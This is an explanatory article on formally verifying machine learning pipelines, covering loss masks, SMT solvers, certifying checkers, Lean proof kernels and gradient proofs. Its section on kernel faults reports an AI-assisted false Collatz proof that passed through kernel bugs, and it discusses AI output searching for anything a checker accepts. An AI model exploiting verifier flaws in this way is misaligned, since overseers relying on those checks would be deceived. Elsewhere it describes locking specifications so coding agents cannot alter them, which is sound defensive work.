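# Formal verification of machine learning training, evaluation and deployment pipelines

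## What formal verification means for a machine learning pipeline

A machine learning pipeline is the software that prepares data, trains a model on it, evaluates the model and serves it to users. Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a program or design meets a stated specification for every input the specification allows. Engineers already use it on processors, compilers and aircraft software, but its use in machine learning is newer. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) found that the large majority of existing methods verified trained neural networks, while only a few dealt with data preparation or training.

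A proof has to start from a statement of what should be true. People write the pipeline code that removes duplicate documents or averages gradients across processors, and they can usually say what it should do, whereas nobody writes a model's parameters by hand or can say in advance what each of them should be.

### The stages and their software

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the stages because the institute published its data, training and evaluation code, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists the tools by name.

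Data preparation comes first. The program datamap-rs processes the raw text, duplodocus removes duplicate documents, and dolma3 holds the recipes for mixing sources. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. For a chat model, a chat template also lays out each conversation as a single string, with markers that show whose turn it is.

The software then repeats the training step many times. In each step, it runs a batch of tokens through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Olmo 3 uses OLMo-core for pretraining, where the model learns from general text, and Open Instruct for post-training,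 where it learns to follow instructions and to reason.

The training step relies on software that compiles the model and distributes the work. A researcher typically writes the model in PyTorch, a Python library, as operations on arrays of numbers. Other software picks a GPU kernel for each operation (a low-level program that carries it out on a graphics processor) and splits the work over many processors. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three frameworks that do the splitting: Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan. Projects often modify these frameworks. For example, the open model family in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was released with its own version of Megatron-LM. Finding an error late is expensive because training runs are so large. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the checkpoint, on a cluster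 of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

Evaluation software puts benchmark questions to the model, extracts its answers and scores them. Olmo 3 uses OLMES for this, and a companion tool, decon, deals with benchmark questions that have leaked into the training data. Finally, a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang loads the trained parameters and responds to users' requests. Faults in serving can be hard to notice. *Ekka* (2026) describes one kind that leaves the model's text looking valid while its benchmark accuracy drops.

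### A fault that the loss curve hides

The loss can fall just as smoothly when a run is training on the wrong thing, even though engineers usually take a falling loss as a sign that the run is going well.

When developers train a chat model on example conversations, they want it to learn to write the assistant's replies, and have no wish for it to learn to write the user's questions. So the software applies a loss mask, which, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, sets the loss to zero on every token outside the assistant's replies. If ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, and the mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest, the run reports

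L = Σ mᵢℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

Wen and colleagues found a mask for the model GLM-5.3-Flash that wrongly excluded the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. The loss still fell as usual because mᵢ = 0 at the end of every reply, which leaves the model's errors there out of L.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes cruder versions of the same fault. If the mask is all zeros, the model learns nothing, and if the mask is missing, the model also trains on system prompts and tool results. The paper's remedy is a one-line check that the mask contains at least one 1. This check is useful for catching an all-zero mask, but the GLM-5.3-Flash mask would have passed it.

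### Tests and proofs

A tester who suspects the mask is wrong would choose some conversations, run the code on them and compare the results with masks known to be right. Wen and colleagues do this thoroughly, comparing every row of several representative datasets with a reference they build from the official chat template. Their result still covers only those rows, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ different texts of just ten tokens. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) likewise contrasts tests, which cover only the finite data someone has tried, with formal verification, which rests on mathematical reasoning about the system.

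A proof begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a component must do. The mask's specification might be that, for every well-formed conversation and every position i, mᵢ = 1 exactly when token i belongs to an assistant reply or is the token that ends one. The proof can use induction on the number of turns. It shows that the statement holds for an empty conversation, and that if it holds for a conversation of n turns, it also holds after one more turn, whatever text that turn contains. Together, these two steps prove the statement for conversations of every length, including those a tester would not think to try.

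The proof covers only "well-formed" conversations, which might exclude one in which a user has pasted the template's end-of-turn marker into a message. The proof guarantees nothing for such an input, so someone has to make sure it never arrives or extend the specification to cover it.

The other weak spot is the specification. If its author forgets the clause about the token that ends a reply, the faulty mask meets the specification and can be proved correct. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *TorchLean* that, in model verification, a robustness certificate for the wrong attention mask is still a certificate, "but not for the intended computation". The method in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) locks specifications so that the AI agents writing the code can't change them later, but the paper is explicit that a wrong specification can be locked in as easily as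 a right one. Somebody therefore has to read the specification and check that it matches what they meant.

By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no program can decide for every other program whether it is correct. So every verification tool has some limitation, as Urban and Miné explain. It may need human help, handle only some programs, or sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct one. They require every tool to be sound, meaning that whatever it establishes must be true of the program's actual executions. In practice, soundness holds only under certain conditions. For example, a proof may treat numbers as exact when the hardware rounds them. Urban and Miné ask toolmakers to state such conditions openly.

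### The tools, and what remains on trust

A **proof assistant** is a program that checks proofs written by people or AI systems. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. George and colleagues used Lean to prove that backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients during training, returns the true derivative for a broad class of models.

Proof assistants are large, with editors, libraries and automation that hunts for proofs, and any of this may contain bugs. Nearly all of it can do so harmlessly, because a small program inside, the **proof kernel**, checks every logical step before the assistant accepts a theorem. The automation can propose a nonsensical step in the gradient proof, and the kernel will reject it. (The name is an unlucky coincidence. A proof kernel has nothing to do with a GPU kernel, and in *TorchLean* the GPU kernels that multiply the matrices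 lie outside what Lean's proof kernel has checked.)

An **SMT solver** works with much less human guidance. It takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and decides automatically whether any values satisfy all of them at once. To verify a program, one asks the solver for a counterexample. Suppose a data loader deals out n rows to four workers, b = ⌊n/4⌋ rows each: worker 0 takes the first b rows, worker 1 the next b, and so on. Does every row reach a worker? The question for the solver is whether there are whole numbers n, b and r, none of them negative, with

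4b ≤ n < 4b + 4 and 4b ≤ r < n,

which would make r a real row that lies beyond the last worker's share. There are. With n = 10 each worker gets two rows, and rows 8 and 9 vanish from training. Now let the last worker take everything from row 3b onwards. A missing row would have to satisfy both r ≥ n and r < n, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the loader is right for every n.

Verus, a verifier for Rust, applies this method to whole programs. Philipp describes how it translates a program and its specification into queries for the solver z3, and accepts a function only if z3 returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) on every query for it. He also points out that anyone can check the ten-row counterexample by hand, but a bare "unsat" gives a reader nothing to check, and solvers have had bugs that made them return it wrongly. One remedy is to have the solver write out a certificate that a small,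 separate program can check.

The **trusted computing base** is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. If Verus verifies the data loader, the base includes the specification, the translation into solver queries, the Z3 solver, the Rust compiler and the processor. Bugs in code outside the base cannot make the proved statement false. People tend to forget the compiler, but Urban and Miné note that under the aviation software standard, a proof about source code does not count for the machine code unless the compilation is certified too. Philipp's published list of what must still be trusted in his own system includes a proof kernel, two compilers, the parsers that read the input files, the code that prints the verdict, and the human who reviewed the specifications.

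Applying a proof to a machine learning pipeline involves many assumptions. For example, George and colleagues prove their gradient theorem for exact real numbers, but a GPU computes with rounded ones. Applying the theorem to an actual run requires trusting, or separately justifying, the rounding, the GPU kernels and the vendor's libraries.

### Correct software, model properties and safety

When a developer announces that a training system is "verified", listeners may hear three quite different claims.

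Formally verifying a machine learning pipeline can mean proving that its software meets its specification, for example that the mask selects the right tokens, the data loader drops no rows, and the scoring code counts correct answers as correct.

Another is that the trained model has some property. The most heavily studied is stability under small changes to the input. Take an image x and a small number ε. The model M is stable at x if every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε gets the same label, that is, if

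maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε implies M(x′) = M(x).

Stability is a property of the function that the finished parameters compute. Methods for proving it take the parameters as given, regardless of how they were produced. Some of these methods also use SMT solvers, which is probably one reason people confuse claims about the model with claims about the pipeline. Even for a model, stability is a modest property. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) calls stable predictions "not enough" and asks whether the explanation of a prediction is stable too.

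The remaining claim is that the model is safe or useful. No one has a formal statement of this claim that would satisfy everybody, because safety and usefulness depend on who uses the model, for what, and what counts as harm. The term "safety property" is confusing here, because in the verification literature it can mean a model property as narrow as a network's output staying positive for inputs in a given range.

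The claims come apart in practice. A flawless pipeline, fed on instructions for fraud, will produce a model that is good at fraud. A pipeline with a faulty mask may produce an image classifier or a chatbot that passes whatever property check one runs on it afterwards. A proof about a pipeline addresses the correctness of the software, and on its own it establishes neither of the other claims. (Privacy is a partial exception. A privacy guarantee describes how the training procedure treats each person's data, so a proof about the procedure can deliver it directly.)

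Correct software still matters for safety because much of what developers know about a model's safety comes from evaluation scores, which software computes. If the evaluation harness parses answers incorrectly, or the serving engine loads different parameters from those evaluated, the scores may not accurately describe the model people are using.

There is a case for proving pipeline software correct, but the amount of software makes this difficult. Wen and colleagues describe training jobs as combinations of code that different teams change on their own schedules. A proof of all of it would be enormous and soon out of date. Some of the code also has no specification worth proving. For example, a learned filter that picks out "high-quality" web pages is useful if the resulting model is better, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the filter to be correct. Such filters, search procedures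 and optimisers are heuristic code, meaning code that has no proof and whose results may be wrong.

A small verified core, meaning code proved to meet its specification, might certify useful properties of a pipeline while the code around it stays heuristic. But it might certify only trivial properties, or the serious faults might lie in the interactions between components, which no specification covers. The approach looks promising for the loss mask, at least. A short verified checker could examine each conversation's mask before it is used in training, without changing the code that produces the masks. It would have stopped the GLM-5.3-Flash run before the first step if its specification had covered the token that ends a reply.

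## How a small checker can certify the output of unverified code

Engineers can guard against errors in unproved code by checking every result, as the mask checker would, by replacing the code with proved code, or by restricting what it can do.

Proving a component correct once, for all inputs, gives the strongest result. Once a solver has confirmed that a data loader reaches every row for every n, nobody needs to check its rows again. But the proof covers only one version of the code, and each edit requires a new or repaired proof. This approach suits short components that rarely change.

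A component can instead remain unverified and produce a certificate with each result. The certificate is extra data that makes the result easy to check. A verified checker uses it to check each result, and the pipeline uses only the results that pass. Engineers then have to prove only the checker correct, so they can rewrite the component or replace it with a learned model without changing the proof.

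Certificates help less when the danger is in what the code does, such as deleting files or sending data out of the company. In those cases, engineers can let the unverified code act only through a verified gate, which allows or blocks each action under a fixed rule. For example, an AI agent might request any file on the disk, but the gate would open only those in one folder.

Most pipeline code is long, changes often and transforms data, so certificates seem to suit much of it best. They are worth using only if checking a result is much easier than producing it.

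### Origins in operating systems and compilers

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula considered an operating system that has to run a program from an untrusted supplier. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The system scans the program's machine code and generates a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. The supplier must send a proof of this formula with the program. If the proof passes the system's checker, the program can run at full speed without further monitoring.

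The program's supplier does the harder work, because finding a proof can take ingenuity while checking one is mechanical. The method also protects against tampering without cryptography. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiving system derives the formula to be proved from the altered version, and the old proof either fails or shows that the altered program is also safe.

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman applied a similar idea to compilers in *Translation Validation* (1998). Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of work, and its developers may have to redo much of the proof for the next release. Pnueli and his colleagues instead left the compiler unproved and checked each run with a separate program. It compared the compiler's input with its output and tried to prove that the output did what the input required. Their compiler translated Signal, a language for control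 systems, into C. A compiler bug that affects only unusual programs does no harm under this scheme, because validation fails whenever the compiler mistranslates one.

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues brought together many examples from ordinary algorithms in their survey *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A simple one is the greatest common divisor. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, a certifying program returns 18 together with the numbers 4 and −5, because

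4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18.

The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198 and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side of this equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. The check doesn't depend on how the program found 4 and −5.

### The theorem a checker needs

Let G be the thing in question, such as a program or a computation graph (a model written as operations joined by the arrays of numbers that pass between them). Let P be a property and C a certificate. Someone has to prove that, for all G, P and C,

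check(G, P, C) = true implies that P holds of G.

Because the theorem is stated for all C, it holds whether the certificate came from a careful engineer, a buggy compiler, a language model or an attacker.

This theorem is the checker's soundness. Its converse is completeness: whenever P holds of G, some certificate exists that the checker accepts. Engineers can give up some completeness because its failures are visible. The checker rejects a good result, the job stops, and somebody can fall back on a slower version of the code that does pass. An unsound checker fails silently, since a wrong result goes on to the next stage with a certificate attached. Tests are poor protection against this because the certificates that a checker wrongly accepts may be too rare for tests to find, while an unverified program that searches millions of candidates for one that passes may well find one.

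For some properties, no checker can be both sound and complete. Suppose such a checker existed for the property "this program never crashes". One could run a program while trying every possible certificate in order of length. Eventually either the program would crash or a certificate would pass, so this procedure would decide for every program whether it crashes, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

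A checker that rejects every proof is sound but useless, so completeness also needs measuring. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean proof checkers on a common set of tests, measures both soundness and completeness. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* lists an experimental checker that rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* lists another checker, written by an AI agent, that declines any proof that uses features it doesn't support.

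### Checking a matrix product

Some results are easy to check without a certificate. Matrix multiplication is an important example because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a large model.

Suppose unproved code returns a matrix C that should equal AB, where all the matrices are n by n. Computing AB again by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test. Choose a random vector r, each of whose n entries is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and check whether

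A(Br) = Cr.

The brackets matter here. Br is a vector, and so is A(Br), so the checker never has to multiply one matrix by another.

If C = AB, the two sides always agree in exact arithmetic. If C is wrong, let D = AB − C. This matrix has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is then

d·rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other entries of r. Whatever those other entries are, this comes to s if rⱼ = 0 and to s + d if rⱼ = 1. The two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

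A two-by-two example shows this. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the code returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. C passes the check exactly half the time, because two of the four possible vectors r don't reveal the error. These are (0, 0) and (1, 0), which both multiply the faulty column by zero. The other two, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal it. With (0, 1), for example, A(Br) is (22, 50) while Cr is (22, 51).

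If the test is repeated with fresh vectors, a wrong C survives 20 trials with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Each trial needs three matrix-vector products, about 3n² multiplications in all, which is 3/n of the n³ needed to recompute the product. For 4096 by 4096 matrices, that fraction is about 1/1365, so 20 trials take about 1.5% as many multiplications as recomputing the product.

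The theorem for this checker bounds the probability that it accepts a wrong product. For all A, B and C with C ≠ AB, the checker accepts after k trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. An engineer has to choose k so that a miss is unlikely across the whole run. If a fault corrupts a million products, 20 trials on each could still let one through, whereas 40 trials would make even one miss very unlikely, with an overhead of about 3%.

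The vectors also have to be unpredictable, because someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being detected. The percentages count multiplications, so they slightly overstate the time saved. A GPU has to fetch three whole matrices from memory for each trial and does very little arithmetic with each number. Testing all 20 vectors together helps, because the GPU then fetches the matrices only once.

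Exact arithmetic is a bigger assumption. GPUs round their results, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the code is correct. A checker that required equality would reject good products, so it needs a tolerance, and someone has to justify its size.

### When there is no cheap check

Freivalds' test saves work only when both matrices are large. When a model generates text for a single user, one token at a time, it mostly multiplies a matrix by one vector, y = Ax, which takes n² multiplications. The test takes at least as many, because the checker has to multiply A by a random vector, so it is no faster than recomputing y. If A stays fixed, as it does after training, the checker can compute rᵀA once, keep r secret, and then compare (rᵀA)x with rᵀy for each new y, using only about 2n multiplications. During training, A changes at every step, so the checker would have to recompute rᵀA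 each time and would lose the saving.

For a lot of other code, no known simple check is better than running it again. A second run may expose a random hardware fault, but it doubles the computation, and two runs of the same faulty code will usually give the same wrong answer.

Some properties of a program's output are hard to certify. For example, a program might decide how to split a model over 1,024 processors. A checker can easily confirm that the plan fits in memory by adding up what it places on each processor. Confirming that no faster plan exists is much harder, because computer scientists know of no general certificate of optimality for this kind of scheduling problem that stays short as the problem grows, and most suspect that none exists. Engineers can do without one, because a slow plan wastes money but doesn't harm the model if a checker has confirmed that the plan computes the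 right function.

There may also be no property to check. "This mixture of data will make a better model" is a prediction, and testing it requires training the model. A checker could usefully confirm that the mixture has the proportions its recipe requires, but experiments are needed to find out whether the recipe is good.

### A 17-million-line proof

Proof kernels provide the strongest evidence that the method works at scale. In the notation above, a theorem's statement supplies G and P, the proof is C, and the kernel is the checker.

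On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero and is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable account of the argument.

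A day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, issued a joint statement of "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. The communities gave four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
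- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's library without errors, and all got the same export file.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the library is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers had accepted the exported proof.

The export file matters because Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might interfere with the kernel. The export contains only definitions and proof steps, stored as data that is not executed.

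Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, independently confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Without the axiom check, the other checks would mean little, because Lean lets an author assume anything as an axiom, including the Riemann Hypothesis. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers of the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that in Sutherland's log, the official kernel's check of the full export was still running on 22 November. By then the official kernel had replayed the modules themselves, and other checkers had accepted the full export, so this looks like a minor gap.

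Nobody had to trust Claude or think its code was good to accept the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post by Alpöge: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." Anthropic (2026) describes another such proof, with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, which independent checkers also examined.

Mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true as well as establish it. The number theorist James Maynard pointed out this difference, as TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports. An engineer with a certified execution plan may care less about the explanation, because she usually only needs to know that the plan computes the right function.

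### Faults in proof kernels

Lean's kernel is small and many people have studied it, yet it had several soundness faults in the summer of 2026. The release notes of 22 July from Lean (2026) describe a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault allowed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel to get any theorem accepted. It did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrustworthy sources.

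On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account at length. When one type definition sits inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition and checks that. If none of the type's fields mentioned a parameter, the auxiliary definition omitted it and the kernel never checked it. One could hide a malformed expression in that parameter and use it to prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

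Developers wrote a fix within an hour of the formal report on 28 July. In that day's release notes, Lean (2026) warned that the fault worked even against comparator. By 10 August, the version 4.33.0 release notes (Lean, 2026) listed five soundness faults, including these two, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could mislead people who used comparator without an outside checker.

The usual safeguard against a bug in the kernel is to run several kernels. Programmers have written Lean kernels in Rust, C++, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

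The Collatz case shows how far to trust this. The main outside kernel, nanoda, examined the spot that the official kernel skipped. But a version of nanoda from a week earlier had an unrelated fault, a missing check on a name, which let through exactly the kind of expression hidden in Kumar's proof. The false proof therefore passed both the official kernel and that version of nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code.

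A second kernel helps a great deal against accidental errors. If two kernels each miss one bad proof in a million, for unrelated reasons, they will very rarely miss the same one. This calculation fails when the proof comes from a system that searches for anything the kernels will accept. Kumar thought the timing of the two faults was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such faults. If he is right, anyone who uses a checker on the output of a capable AI system should expect something close to an attack on the checker, even when no person intends one.

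A better defence is to prove the checker sound. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. Those soundness proofs have to assume more than the usual axioms of set theory, because Lean's logic is as strong as those axioms plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. They also assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly, though running kernels written in different languages on different machines reduces that risk somewhat. If the Riemann proof were wrong, it would have to get past these two checkers and several others, even after the summer's repairs.

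### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so people still have to check that the statement means what was intended. This check is about as easy as it gets for the Riemann Hypothesis, which is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Mathlib expresses this in a few lines that rely on its definition of the function, and experts could read those lines and agree that they are right.

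In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the Lean check was not evidence for the written argument.

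Verification tools often work on an exported copy of a model, and George and colleagues point out that some exporters record only the operations performed in one run. If the model takes a different branch on other inputs, the copy lacks that branch. A checker could then prove a true theorem about the copy, but users would be running a different model. George and colleagues therefore treat outside verification tools as untrusted producers of certificates, and have Lean check each certificate against the same graph that their system runs.

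## Proving that gradients and training steps are correct

A training run needs the gradient of the loss at every step. An error in the gradient is hard to notice because, although it may stall or slow training, noisy data or a badly chosen model can do the same. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give an example from Theano, an early deep learning library, in which one model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers agreed that a bug was the likely cause only after running various experiments and comparing Theano with other systems, and they still hadn't found the bug when the paper appeared.

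Backpropagation is well suited to being proved correct once for all inputs, because the algorithm is about ten lines long, rarely changes, and works the same way for every model.

### The backward pass

The computation graph for y = x(x + 1), for example, has two operations, a = x + 1 and y = x·a. At x = 3, the forward pass computes a = 4 and y = 12, and stores both values.

The backward pass goes through the operations in reverse order and computes how fast y changes with each earlier value. In y = x·a, y changes 4 times as fast as x when a is fixed, and 3 times as fast as a when x is fixed, so the multiplication contributes 4 to the gradient for x and 3 to the gradient for a. Since a = x + 1 changes exactly as fast as x, the addition step adds 3 to the gradient for x. The total for x is 4 + 3 = 7, which matches the derivative of x² + x, 2x + 1, at x = 3.

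The code has to add two contributions to the gradient because x affects y along two paths. Code that overwrites the first contribution with the second returns 3, which is wrong but has the right sign. This bug could go unnoticed for a long time. The faulty gradient is x instead of 2x + 1, so a run that starts at x = 3 and takes small steps will move smoothly towards x = 0. The loss falls from 12 to 0 and levels off, as if training had finished, but the true minimum is −1/4, at x = −1/2.

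In a real model the values are arrays. Suppose a graph G computes a function f that turns n numbers into m numbers. Its derivative at x is a matrix Df(x) with m rows and n columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The backward pass starts from a list ȳ of m numbers, one for each output, and should return

backprop(G, x, ȳ) = Df(x)ᵀ ȳ,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the matrix. A whole training graph has one output, the loss, so ȳ is simply 1 and the result is the gradient. Inside the model, ȳ is the gradient that arrives from later layers. For a layer f(x) = Wx, for example, the derivative is W, and the backward pass multiplies ȳ by Wᵀ. The software never has to build Df(x) for the whole model, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter.

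### One lemma per operation, then induction

TorchLean, the Lean system by George and colleagues, has a proof of this equation for graphs of any size. They first prove a lemma for each operation, which shows that its backward rule multiplies by the transpose of its true derivative. This is easy for a matrix product, and they treat a convolution the same way after flattening its arrays into vectors. A function like tanh acts on each number separately, so its derivative is a diagonal matrix. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, takes more work because every output depends on every input. If s = softmax(x), a small change dx in the scores changes probability i by

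sᵢ(dxᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼdxⱼ),

and the lemma shows that the backward rule matches this formula.

The lemmas then combine by induction over the list of operations, in the order in which the forward pass runs them. Let u stand for all the values so far, and suppose the backward pass is correct for the operations that produced them. The next operation adds one more value, so it turns u into (u, op(u)). If the gradients for the old values and the new one are ū and v̄, the transposed derivative of this step turns them into

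ū + D op(u)ᵀ v̄.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the longer graph is the derivative of the new operation times the derivative of the shorter graph. Transposing a product reverses its order, so the backward pass can handle the new operation first and then continue as it would on the shorter graph, where it is correct by assumption.

The faulty code left out the addition shown by the plus sign in the formula. In the example, the gradients for x, a and y start as (0, 0, 1). The multiplication changes the gradients for x and a to (4, 3), and the addition combines these into 4 + 3 = 7.

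The theorem says that for every input x and every ȳ, the backward pass returns Df(x)ᵀȳ, on these conditions:

- The graph is well typed, which means that the shapes of the arrays fit together, and no value depends on itself.
- All numbers are exact real numbers.
- Every operation in the graph has a derivative at every input, and its lemma holds.

George and colleagues first show, without calculus, that pushing a small change δx forward through the graph and taking the dot product with ȳ gives the same number as pulling ȳ back through the graph and taking the dot product with δx. They need calculus only to show that the forward rule is the true derivative. They suggest that this equality also holds for floating-point numbers, which seems too strong, because it relies on a(b + c) = ab + ac, and that does not always hold with rounding.

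The condition on operations limits which models the theorem covers. George and colleagues have lemmas for matrix products, convolutions, layer normalisation, common losses and attention without a mask. They say their proofs don't cover pooling, full GPT-style models or decoder blocks with a causal mask, which stops each token from drawing on later ones. So the theorem doesn't yet apply to a complete language model such as Olmo 3. The graph must also be fixed in advance, so loops have to be unrolled to a known length, and branches that depend on the data can't be represented directly.

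### Points without a derivative

ReLU, one of the most common operations in neural networks, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. For operations that lack a derivative at some inputs, George and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that holds at one input at a time, under explicit conditions. No input to a ReLU may be exactly 0, inputs to a logarithm must be positive, and a maximum may not have ties. At the excluded points the software still returns a number by a fixed convention, but George and colleagues don't claim that this number is a derivative.

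Taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as PyTorch does, can give a wrong gradient even where the whole function is smooth. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the backward pass at x = 0 returns 0.

In practice, a convolution with no bias returns exactly 0 on a black patch of an image, although an exact zero would almost never occur with random real-valued weights. Models usually train well anyway, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

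### Certigrad and random graphs

Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad in an early version of Lean, and describe it as the first use of machine-checked proof to develop a machine learning system. It handles graphs in which some nodes draw random numbers. The loss to minimise is then an average over all possible draws, but each backward pass sees only one set of draws. The most one can ask is that the result be right on average:

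E[backprop] = ∇ E[loss],

where E is the average over the draws and ∇ is the gradient. An estimate with this property is unbiased.

For example, suppose z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the loss is z². The average loss is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. Ordinary backpropagation can't differentiate a random draw with respect to θ. But the program can draw ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and set z = θ + ε. For a fixed ε, the gradient of z² is 2(θ + ε), which averages to 2θ. This rewriting is called reparameterisation. Selsam and colleagues proved that a general version of it is correct. They also proved their main theorem, that Certigrad's gradients are unbiased.

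The main theorem has four preconditions: the graph must be well formed, certain derivatives must exist for every possible draw, the averages must exist, and moving the gradient inside the average must be valid. While trying to prove the original specification, Selsam and colleagues discovered that it lacked some of these preconditions. They also found two bugs in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse. Anyone who trains a model with Certigrad still has to show that the model meets the preconditions, and Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries to do this automatically.

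They had no suitable library of calculus in Lean, so they assumed standard facts about integrals and derivatives as axioms. This is risky because one false axiom can make every statement provable. Their example is the harmless-looking rule x/x = 1. Without the condition that x isn't 0, it gives

0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Their first draft deliberately used axioms that left out some conditions. When they repaired the axioms, they added two of the theorem's four preconditions but didn't change the code.

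Certigrad's developers used it to train a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images through a random step and then reconstructs them, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. On two CPU cores, the loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Lean checks the proofs before the run, so they don't slow it down. Most of the running time goes on matrix arithmetic, which Certigrad hands to Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, so the speed depends largely on unproved code. The theorem applies to an actual run only if Eigen is correct and rounding errors do no harm.

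### Random programs as ordinary functions

*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) extends the same technique. Earlier work described a random program in a proof assistant as a probability distribution, with an integral for each draw, which Lean can't simplify by running it. The paper's translator turns a program, written in a small language based on Python, into an ordinary function whose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn in advance. For example, a program that draws a rate θ and then selects an applicant with probability θ becomes a function of two numbers. The first sets θ, and the second determines whether the applicant is selected. One can then prove which inputs lead to which results.

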